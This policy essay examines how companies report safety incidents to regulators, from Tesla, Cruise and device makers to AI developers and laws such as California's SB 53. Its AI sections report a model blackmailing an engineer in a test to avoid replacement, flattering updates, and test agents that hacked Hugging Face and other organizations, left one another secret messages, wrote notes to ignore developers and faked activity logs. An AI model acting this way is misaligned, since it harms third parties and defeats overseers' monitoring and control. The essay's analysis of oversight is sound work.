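Some of those choices may have been honest. If a very ill patient died after a pump failed, the manufacturer might have believed the illness caused the death. The study can't distinguish such judgments from attempts to avoid attention, but the FDA would have had to read the accounts to find out.

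### Reporting late

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. NHTSA (2025) said that Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla told the agency that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem (Claims Journal, 2025).

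The next month, NHTSA listed 123 possibly late reports in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) and asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, because the reporting deadline runs from that notice. For some reports, Tesla had given the source of its notice as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA asked what employees had done to find those crashes. If data about a crash reached Tesla's servers in January and nobody looked at it until June, Tesla probably had notice in January, since the order counts information received in any form.

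In October, NHTSA revised its request to go beyond late reports, asking why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which *The Independent* had covered, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for reportable crashes. Tesla's answers were due on November 21, 2025.

The inquiry was still open in January 2026. That month, Tesla asked for more time to answer questions about traffic violations, citing the inquiry as one of several investigations straining its staff, according to Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026). In its letters, NHTSA raised "potential" delays and did not accuse Tesla of hiding crashes, so the violation is still only suspected.

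A separate investigation illustrates how a late report might delay a safety update. On June 27, 2024, Tesla reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier, while its Full Self-Driving system was in use. The next day, it began developing an update to the software that detects when the cameras can't see properly, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla later judged that the update might have affected three of nine incidents NHTSA had identified. NHTSA did not say that the report prompted the update, but if the report did, filing it earlier might have brought the update forward by months. NHTSA also said that limits in Tesla's data and labeling could have caused under-reporting.

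Drug makers also miss their reporting deadlines. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined about 1.6 million reports that manufacturers had to send to the FDA within 15 days. It compared the date each manufacturer said it had received the information with the date the FDA received the report, and found that about 10% of the reports were late. Reports of deaths were slightly more likely to be late than reports of other serious reactions.

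Companies can send a first report and add to it later, so the extra time a death may take to investigate is a weak excuse for reporting late. The true share of late reports may also be higher, because the companies supplied the starting dates themselves, and one that gave a later date would have appeared to report on time.

Manufacturers of medical devices usually have 30 days to report. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, covering 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022:

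| When the FDA received the report | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| Within 30 days | 71.0% |
| After 31 to 180 days | 4.5% |
| After more than 180 days | 9.1% |
| Unknown, because a date was missing or invalid | 15.5% |

Two-thirds of the reports known to be late were more than five months overdue, which is hard to explain by a few extra days of checking. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The study doesn't show whether they were careless, overwhelmed or stalling, but the FDA could use it to decide which companies to question first.

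### Leaving out the worst fact

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It did not detect that she was underneath it, so it started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

The federal order required a written account of what had happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA on a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but a technical problem kept the relevant part from playing, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day, but left the dragging out of both the report it then filed and its ten-day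 update. It first described the dragging in a report on November 3, a month after the crash, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*.

NHTSA therefore had the evidence from the first day, but the written report left out the most alarming thing the car did, and someone had to compare the report with the video to notice. A human driver would probably have got out to look for the pedestrian before driving on.

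Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor judgment and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, and did not find a plan to deceive them. But in a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted providing a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation. None of the failures at Honda, Fiat Chrysler or Tesla has led to a comparable admission.

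Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine. It also paid $112,500 to California's utilities commission, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, for a total of about $2.1 million. The employees responsible lost their jobs or left. Cruise checked its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

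NHTSA also made Cruise report its mileage, fleet size, traffic citations and software updates (GM Authority, 2024). The crash-reporting order does not require this information, so NHTSA could get better data on Cruise only after the company had misled it.

### Filing where few people look

Some device makers kept reports out of public view with the FDA's permission. From the late 1990s, the agency let them send periodic summaries of certain well-known problems instead of a separate report on each event. These summaries did not go into the public database that doctors and researchers used.

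Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News found in *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused by Scores of Medical Devices* (2019) that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 in filings that were kept out of the FDA's public database. For surgical staplers, the database contained 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from 2016, while the FDA held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports that the public could not see, so a surgeon who checked the database would have seen fewer than 1% of the reports.

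The companies that used the program complied with their duty to report. The FDA had a sensible reason to accept summaries, which spared its reviewers from reading thousands of nearly identical reports, but it could still have published the summaries. The agency ended the program in 2019 and released its records of about 5.7 million incidents. Tesla's redaction of its crash narratives likewise withholds from the public most of what the regulator is told.

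### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an honest report would cost a company $20 million in lost sales and legal claims. If the company hides the failure, its expected cost is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. On purely financial grounds, hiding pays whenever:

chance of detection × penalty < cost of disclosure

| What the company would lose if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter it |
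|---|---|
| $1.5 million, Cruise's NHTSA penalty | Even certain detection would not be enough |
| $139.4 million, the maximum under the crash-reporting order | About 14% |
| $501.5 million, a $1.5 million penalty plus $500 million from a lost permit | About 4% |

The second row makes the crash-reporting order look stronger than it is, because penalties are capped at $27,874 per violation per day. A company that hid one crash for two years would owe at most about $20.3 million, and reporting the crash would be cheaper only if the company were almost certain to be caught. But if all 123 reports on NHTSA's Tesla list broke the order, the combined penalties would reach the maximum after an average delay of about 41 days.

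The daily rate may also explain why Cruise paid so little. Its first report went uncorrected for 31 days and its second for 23. At today's rate, those 54 days of violations would cost about $1.5 million, close to what Cruise paid. NHTSA did not explain how it set the penalty, but a penalty based on days does not increase with how serious the omission is.

Honda's case shows the opposite problem. The maximum daily fine was $7,000, and Congress had capped the penalty for each series of violations at $35 million, according to Auto Remarketing's *Honda to Pay $70M in NHTSA Penalties*. If each of the 1,729 missing cases counted as a separate violation, Honda would have reached the cap on the third day, and further delay would not have increased the fine.

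Cruise lost far more than its fines. California took away its permit to run driverless cars, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars, according to Fortune (2024). GM's president, Mark Reuss, said it would take years to regain the public's trust. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024 after spending more than $10 billion on the company.

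Only part of that can be counted as a penalty for concealment. California's DMV said both that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety, so Cruise might have lost its permit even if it had been candid. GM was also already losing a great deal of money on robotaxis before the crash.

A company that expects to lose its permit if it tells the truth has more reason to lie. Suppose an honest report carried a 40% chance of losing the $500 million permit. The expected cost of disclosure would rise from $20 million to $220 million, and the chance of detection needed to deter hiding would rise from about 4% to 44%. A regulator can make honest reporting more likely by treating a company that reports a bad crash noticeably better than one that hides it. This may mean restricting a permit after a crash that would otherwise justify revoking it.

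### Do audits and cross-checks work?

An auditor can find out how much is missing from a company's reports, as Honda's did. But regulators didn't order that audit until September 2014, according to Automotive Fleet's *NHTSA Fines Honda $70M for Lapses in Reporting* (2015). Routine audits might have caught the problem sooner, but the case doesn't show how much sooner.

An auditor's honesty depends a lot on who chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants normally hired their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were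 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants went on to reduce their pollution. An auditor of crash reports or AI logs would face a similar temptation to please the client, though checking for missing reports is harder than remeasuring a smokestack's emissions.

Cross-checks compare a company's reports with records it does not control. Fiat Chrysler's experience suggests that even a simple comparison can help. According to Automotive Fleet, the company found the cases missing from its reports while investigating discrepancies NHTSA had noticed.

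Checking employers' reports against a second source can reveal many missing cases. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman, Kalush and colleagues (2006) matched Michigan employers' reports to the government with workers' compensation claims and other records. The national system, which surveyed employers, had missed 61% of the cases, or 68% after the researchers allowed for cases that no source had recorded. Employers did not necessarily hide all of these, since some workers and illnesses fell outside the survey and some employers may not have known about an injury.

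*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) describes how journalists match Tesla's redacted federal reports with local news stories about fatal crashes. They convert the time in each report to local time, compare it with the time police gave, and check the city, vehicle and outcome. This can reveal that driver assistance was on in a crash that the press had covered as an ordinary accident. It can't find a crash that Tesla never reported. Finding those crashes requires starting with the news stories and looking for missing reports, as NHTSA did with the crash covered in *The Independent*.

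Police and news records are especially useful for finding the worst crashes. A severe impact can disable the equipment that would have alerted the manufacturer, as the Office of Senator Markey (2026) pointed out in a letter to NHTSA, but somebody will almost always call the police. Insurance claims could reveal less serious crashes, though, like police reports, they may not mention that the automation was on.

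### Whistleblowers and executives

Employees can reveal things that no outside record contains. In 2000, seven employees of a subsidiary of Guidant, a device maker, wrote anonymously to the FDA about a system for repairing weakened arteries. The company had reported 172 malfunctions and left out 2,628 more, and 12 patients had died. It pleaded guilty to ten felonies in 2003 and paid $92.4 million. The employees had not been promised a reward, so the case is better evidence for giving employees a safe way to report than for paying them to do it.

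Some evidence suggests that financial rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

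US law also lets NHTSA pay whistleblowers from the car industry between 10% and 30% of penalties above $1 million. In 2021 it made its first award, of more than $24 million, to a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall faulty engines. Small penalties reduce these awards as well as deterring companies less. A person who had exposed Cruise's false report could have received at most $450,000 of its $1.5 million penalty, which may be too little for someone who might never work in the industry again.

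Personal liability is meant to give the people who decide what to report a reason not to hide failures. An executive may lose a bonus if a failure becomes public, while shareholders pay the fine if the company gets caught hiding it. One example is Uber's 2016 data breach, in which hackers took data on 57 million users and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a program meant for researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Joe Sullivan, then Uber's security chief, did not tell the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating the company's security. A jury convicted him of obstruction and of concealing a crime in 2022, and he received probation.

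Device executives have faced charges too. In 2018, Olympus and a former executive, Hisao Yabe, pleaded guilty in a case about missing reports of infections linked to the company's medical scopes. Olympus paid $85 million.

Such prosecutions are rare, and nobody has good figures on whether they make other executives more honest. They might encourage executives to avoid learning about failures, since prosecutors in a case like Sullivan's have to prove what the defendant knew. US food and drug law partly removes ignorance as a defense, because an executive who had the authority to prevent a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor without having known about it.

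## What AI developers disclose without a legal duty

AI developers voluntarily publish information about new models, attackers they have caught, updates that went wrong and, occasionally, how people use their products. Outsiders can check some of this by using the system, but they usually have to trust the company about anything that depends on the company's logs.

### System cards and misuse reports

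In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic described a test in which the model read fictional company emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it with another model and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement would share its values. Outsiders with access to a released model can set up a similar test, and Anthropic later published code for running such tests on models from several developers. Outsiders can't test versions that the company never released, or find out which results it left out of the card.

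Companies have also decided whether and when to publish a card. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about three weeks before its model card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. California's SB 53 now requires a basic version of these documents for new frontier models.

Misuse reports describe people who used a model to do harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 organizations and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic didn't name the targets or publish technical traces that other companies could search for, and some security researchers complained that they could neither confirm the account nor use it to defend themselves. OpenAI's reports on online influence campaigns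 are easier to check when they name websites or social media accounts. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since February 2024, but that total depends partly on how hard the company searched for such networks.

### Accounts of faulty updates

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI said the model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Users posted examples online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the rollout.

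In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it had released an update that made its model flatter people. It had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good. None of the tests it used to approve releases measured flattery. Only OpenAI could reveal that its testers had noticed something wrong, although outsiders could confirm the flattery themselves.

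Anthropic published a similar account that September, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, after weeks of complaints that Claude's answers had become worse. It blamed three bugs in the systems that run the model, the first of which appeared on August 5. One bug sent requests to the wrong type of server. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and about 30% of the people who used Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) during that period had at least one message misrouted. Few accounts of AI failures include figures like these for how many requests and users were affected. Anthropic's tests had missed the decline, and its privacy rules had limited engineers' access to the conversations that would have helped them find it.

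In both cases, users complained publicly before the company explained what had happened. A company faces much less pressure over a fault that its customers can't see. If an update made an AI agent overlook scanned letters from doctors, as in the electricity example, the affected households would be unlikely to find one another and compare their experiences.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

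Developers sometimes publish statistics on how people use their systems. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups could overlap. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

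Outsiders could not have produced these estimates and cannot easily check them. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are hard to measure because they are rare. If its detection method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000, 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be errors. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition worse, since many of its users would have been in distress anyway.

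OpenAI said its newest model gave far fewer unsuitable answers in these conversations. The clinicians who judged the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in the *New York Times* that the company had not published figures for earlier months, so readers couldn't tell whether the problem was getting better or worse.

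### Scoring what companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. This probably overstates the change in companies' behavior, because the researchers had revised the indicators and added several companies, including xAI. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models and with what effects.

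In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including one to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on public evidence that they had complied. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

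A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent security could score zero if it didn't publish the details, and it might have good reasons not to. A high score doesn't guarantee good security either, since OpenAI led this ranking less than a year before its models broke into another company's systems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, arose during OpenAI's internal testing. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, but OpenAI was running it with reduced safeguards to measure its hacking ability. The incident fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

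Hugging Face detected and contained an intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, the company said that an AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. Hugging Face didn't know whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed whose model it was five days later.

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which the company published on August 26 with a full technical report. The June 27 alert is in that technical report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

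| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent leaving messages for others, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff let the test continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed, then resumed testing |
| July 11–12 | The models broke into Hugging Face's systems |
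| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19 | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its models to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

How quickly OpenAI disclosed its role depends on which date counts as notice. It disclosed one day after connecting its models to the attack, 24 days after the June alert, and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the forbidden internet access. The attack on Hugging Face hadn't happened yet in May, but an agent getting onto the internet from a supposedly isolated test was a near miss, and a reporting rule that covered near misses might have led OpenAI to investigate sooner.

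According to the first disclosure, OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally. Readers learned only in August that another team had seen warning signs in May and that the people who handled the July 5 incident hadn't understood their significance. Fortune (2026) reported three days after the first disclosure that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal authorities.

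### What Anthropic, Meta and Google found

Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had broken into three organizations during tests. Meta then disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. A spokesperson for Irregular, the startup that ran Meta's test, said the cause was a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

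OpenAI's disclosure is a good example of what companies can learn from one another's failures. A fault at one contractor can affect several developers, and each may see only its own case. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the disclosure led other companies to check their own tests.

In May, Google's models hacked three companies during tests run by Irregular. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

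### From one victim to 100

OpenAI's search for other affected organizations took much longer. On July 28, it said its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and a few more accounts in other tests. The August report identified one of the affected parties as a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

On September 4, outside researchers reported that AI agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a little-used German wiki for software developers. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode and promised a policy for reporting such behavior (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had known about the posts for weeks. Four days later, Senator Blumenthal (2026)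 wrote to OpenAI that its agents had tried to evade safeguards more extensively than it had previously disclosed.

OpenAI published the policy on September 16, along with reports of six more incidents, the earliest from the previous October. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that any employee can flag a case, and staff who think a case should be public can appeal to senior leaders if colleagues overrule them. OpenAI will publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, generally those involving other organizations, will take longer. OpenAI may publish an early notice in those cases, but the policy allows the most time for the cases that outsiders could most need to know about.

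*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by September 25, OpenAI had notified dozens of outside parties and found 53 cases in which agents had posted users' images to image-hosting sites through unlisted links. In a September 30 update, the company put the number of notices at 100, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the total covers notices sent by September 26.

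OpenAI sent notices when its models had bypassed an organization's security, might have disrupted an online service, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. The last category covers what OpenAI calls "agent spam", such as unwanted posts, so the total of more than 100 groups notified includes more than break-ins. The total also rose because OpenAI was still working backward month by month through its records, which held about 50 petabytes of data according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). A longer search finds more old incidents even if the models' behavior hasn't changed.

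### Would the public have found out anyway?

OpenAI deserves some credit for its July disclosure, because Hugging Face didn't know whose model had attacked it and no reporting law required OpenAI to say. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company "nonzero credit" in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* for disclosing quickly once it realized its models were responsible, but points out that Hugging Face had already reported the attack to the authorities. If OpenAI had kept quiet, investigators might have traced the attack to it, and the concealment could have hurt it far more than the disclosure did. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do about an incident that nobody else had noticed.

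In several other cases, someone outside the company disclosed the incident first or pushed the company to disclose it. Researchers exposed the wiki posts, and Google made its disclosure after a newspaper asked questions. On June 18, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health spending statistics. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, and said the company had taken too long to reveal it. The government said no personal information had been exposed, but it would have wanted to know about the intrusion before it could be sure of that.

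The six incidents OpenAI published in September are better evidence that voluntary disclosure can work. Some happened entirely inside OpenAI's training systems, where outsiders had almost no chance of finding them. In one, an unreleased model wrote itself notes to ignore its developers' instructions, and OpenAI counted 27 such notes. Publishing this gave other developers something specific to look for. But the oldest incident was about 11 months old by the time it was published, and readers can't tell how many others OpenAI considered but didn't publish.

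Outside investigators can help with that problem if the company gives them enough access. METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published their own report on the models' behavior on the same day as OpenAI's. Blumenthal cited reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures. OpenAI later fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Duball cites. One said they had been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its rules. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, and whether or not the firings were justified, they give its employees a reason to be more careful about what they tell outside investigators.

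OpenAI has since asked for a broader legal duty, urging California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of such incidents covers conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the wiki posts.

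### The September 2026 White House commitments

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls work, and set up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The controls are meant to monitor models' capabilities and alignment and to stop the models from hacking other systems (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

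Under these commitments, companies therefore report to their own directors. None of the steps described in either account requires a company to publish an auditor's report, tell the government about an incident or warn an affected organization. If the accord had applied earlier in 2026, OpenAI's board might have learned about the May and June warning signs in time to act on them, but Hugging Face would have had no new right to hear about them. The 2023 commitments included a promise of public reporting, though they didn't have board committees to check the companies' work.

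External auditors could help substantially, but the Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that much depends on who chooses and pays them. A developer that hires its own auditor and controls which records the auditor sees could easily get a report that is too favorable.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the commitments voluntary, while Trump called them "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other". Trump also suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the arrangement, but the White House announced no penalties for breaking it. The companies and the president left open the possibility of making the commitments law. After the signing, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said developers would have to make the commitments more specific and work out how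 to carry them out.

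## Which AI incidents the law requires developers to report

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union go further than the White House commitments by requiring developers to report some incidents. Most of these requirements apply only after serious harm, so California did not require OpenAI to tell the state about its models' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI and some legislators now want laws that cover dangerous behavior before anyone gets hurt.

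### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any critical safety incident, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines as one of four things:

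- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior.

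A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

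New York's RAISE Act originally set its own reporting threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The final version adopts California's definition, according to Sidhu and colleagues. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the governor signed the amendment in March 2026. New York kept its reporting deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

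Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. KPMG (2026) describes it as based on SB 53 and the RAISE Act, with some additional requirements. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. From 2028, large developers will also need an annual independent audit, which neither of the other two laws requires.

The state laws apply to the company that trained the model. The electricity company in the earlier example rents its model, so it would not have to report the woman's hospital admission.

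The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps keep a power grid safe. The other applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which are classed in the act as models with systemic risk. These developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act sets no specific deadlines for them, but a voluntary code of practice does.

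| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU: high-risk systems | EU: models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | The system's provider | The model's provider |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | The same, and the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
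| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, an appropriate authority such as the police | The state | National authorities | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
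| What becomes public | An anonymized annual summary, from 2027 | Reports are exempt from public-records law | No general duty to publish reports | No general duty to publish reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 in the original act | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

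In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A delay would in effect also postpone the reporting duty, which applies only to high-risk systems. The proposal did not suspend the separate duty for general-purpose models.

The Commission also published draft guidance on serious incidents in September 2025. Its standard for causation is fairly broad. If an AI system misreads a medical scan and a doctor relies on that reading, the patient's injury can count as a serious incident, even though the doctor made the final decision.

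Few other countries have such rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which leaves out the United States and China, has 105 entries on serious incident reporting. In 78 of them, the researchers confirmed that there was no rule. The other 27 describe provisions that require or merely recommend some kind of report. In the study, Australia and the UK each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two on incident reporting.

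### A death, a near miss and many small losses

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take, gets a wrong answer and dies. One death is far below SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk. His family might argue that the company had lost control of its model, but the law doesn't define "loss of control". The company would probably reply that the chatbot gave a bad answer while working under its usual controls. If that reading is right, the company wouldn't have to report the death.

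The EU rules are more likely to cover this death, because they include incidents that lead to a death "directly or indirectly". An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, but if it runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer has a duty to report, and would have 10 days to do so under the code of practice. The developer would still have to hear about the death and have some reason to connect it with the chatbot.

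In a second case, an AI agent orders a substation to shut down, and an engineer cancels the order just before it would have cut power to a city. Neither California nor New York would require a report unless the agent had also deceived its developer in the way the definition describes. The EU would not require one either, because nothing was disrupted. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* finds that all four EU categories require harm to have already occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights.

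Even a real blackout might not have to be reported. If the agent caused $2 billion in damage by mistake, the incident would meet California's damage threshold, but the agent would not have attacked anything, done anything that would be a crime if a person did it, helped with a weapon or evaded anyone's control. In the EU, the disruption has to be both serious and irreversible, so a company could argue that it doesn't have to report a blackout that ends the next morning.

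It is even harder to tell whether many small harms add up to a reportable incident. Suppose a billing agent overcharges three million customers by $400 each, for a total of $1.2 billion. California counts only damage from "a single incident", and a billing error isn't theft, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it had three million minor errors and no critical safety incident.

EU law handles some harms of this kind better. If a hiring system unlawfully rejects older applicants, the breach of their rights can count as a serious incident, with no minimum number of victims. But a single rejection rarely shows that anything is wrong. The provider has to compare many decisions to find the pattern, and a reporting deadline doesn't require that comparison.

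### Why California said the intrusion did not qualify

The attack on Hugging Face was the first prominent test of SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement specifies which part of the definition the attack did not meet, but most of the answer is clear from the text of the law.

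The first item, about model weights, applies only if there is death or bodily injury. The models got into Hugging Face's datasets and credentials, but nobody was physically hurt. Even if the models had stolen OpenAI's own weights, OpenAI would not have had to report it under this item unless someone was killed or injured. The law's whistleblower section uses a broader definition that also counts property damage, but that definition doesn't apply to company reports.

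The second item requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The models' conduct fits the definition fairly well, since they evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The scale of the attack doesn't fit, because no published account suggests that it put more than 50 people in danger or threatened $1 billion in property. The law counts intangible property, so stolen data could count toward the total, but the law excludes any fall in a company's share value.

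The third item is loss of control. OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but this item also requires death or bodily injury.

The fourth item, deception, is the only one that does not require harm, and it is much harder to dismiss. According to Mission Local, METR's independent report found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting a developer's monitoring.

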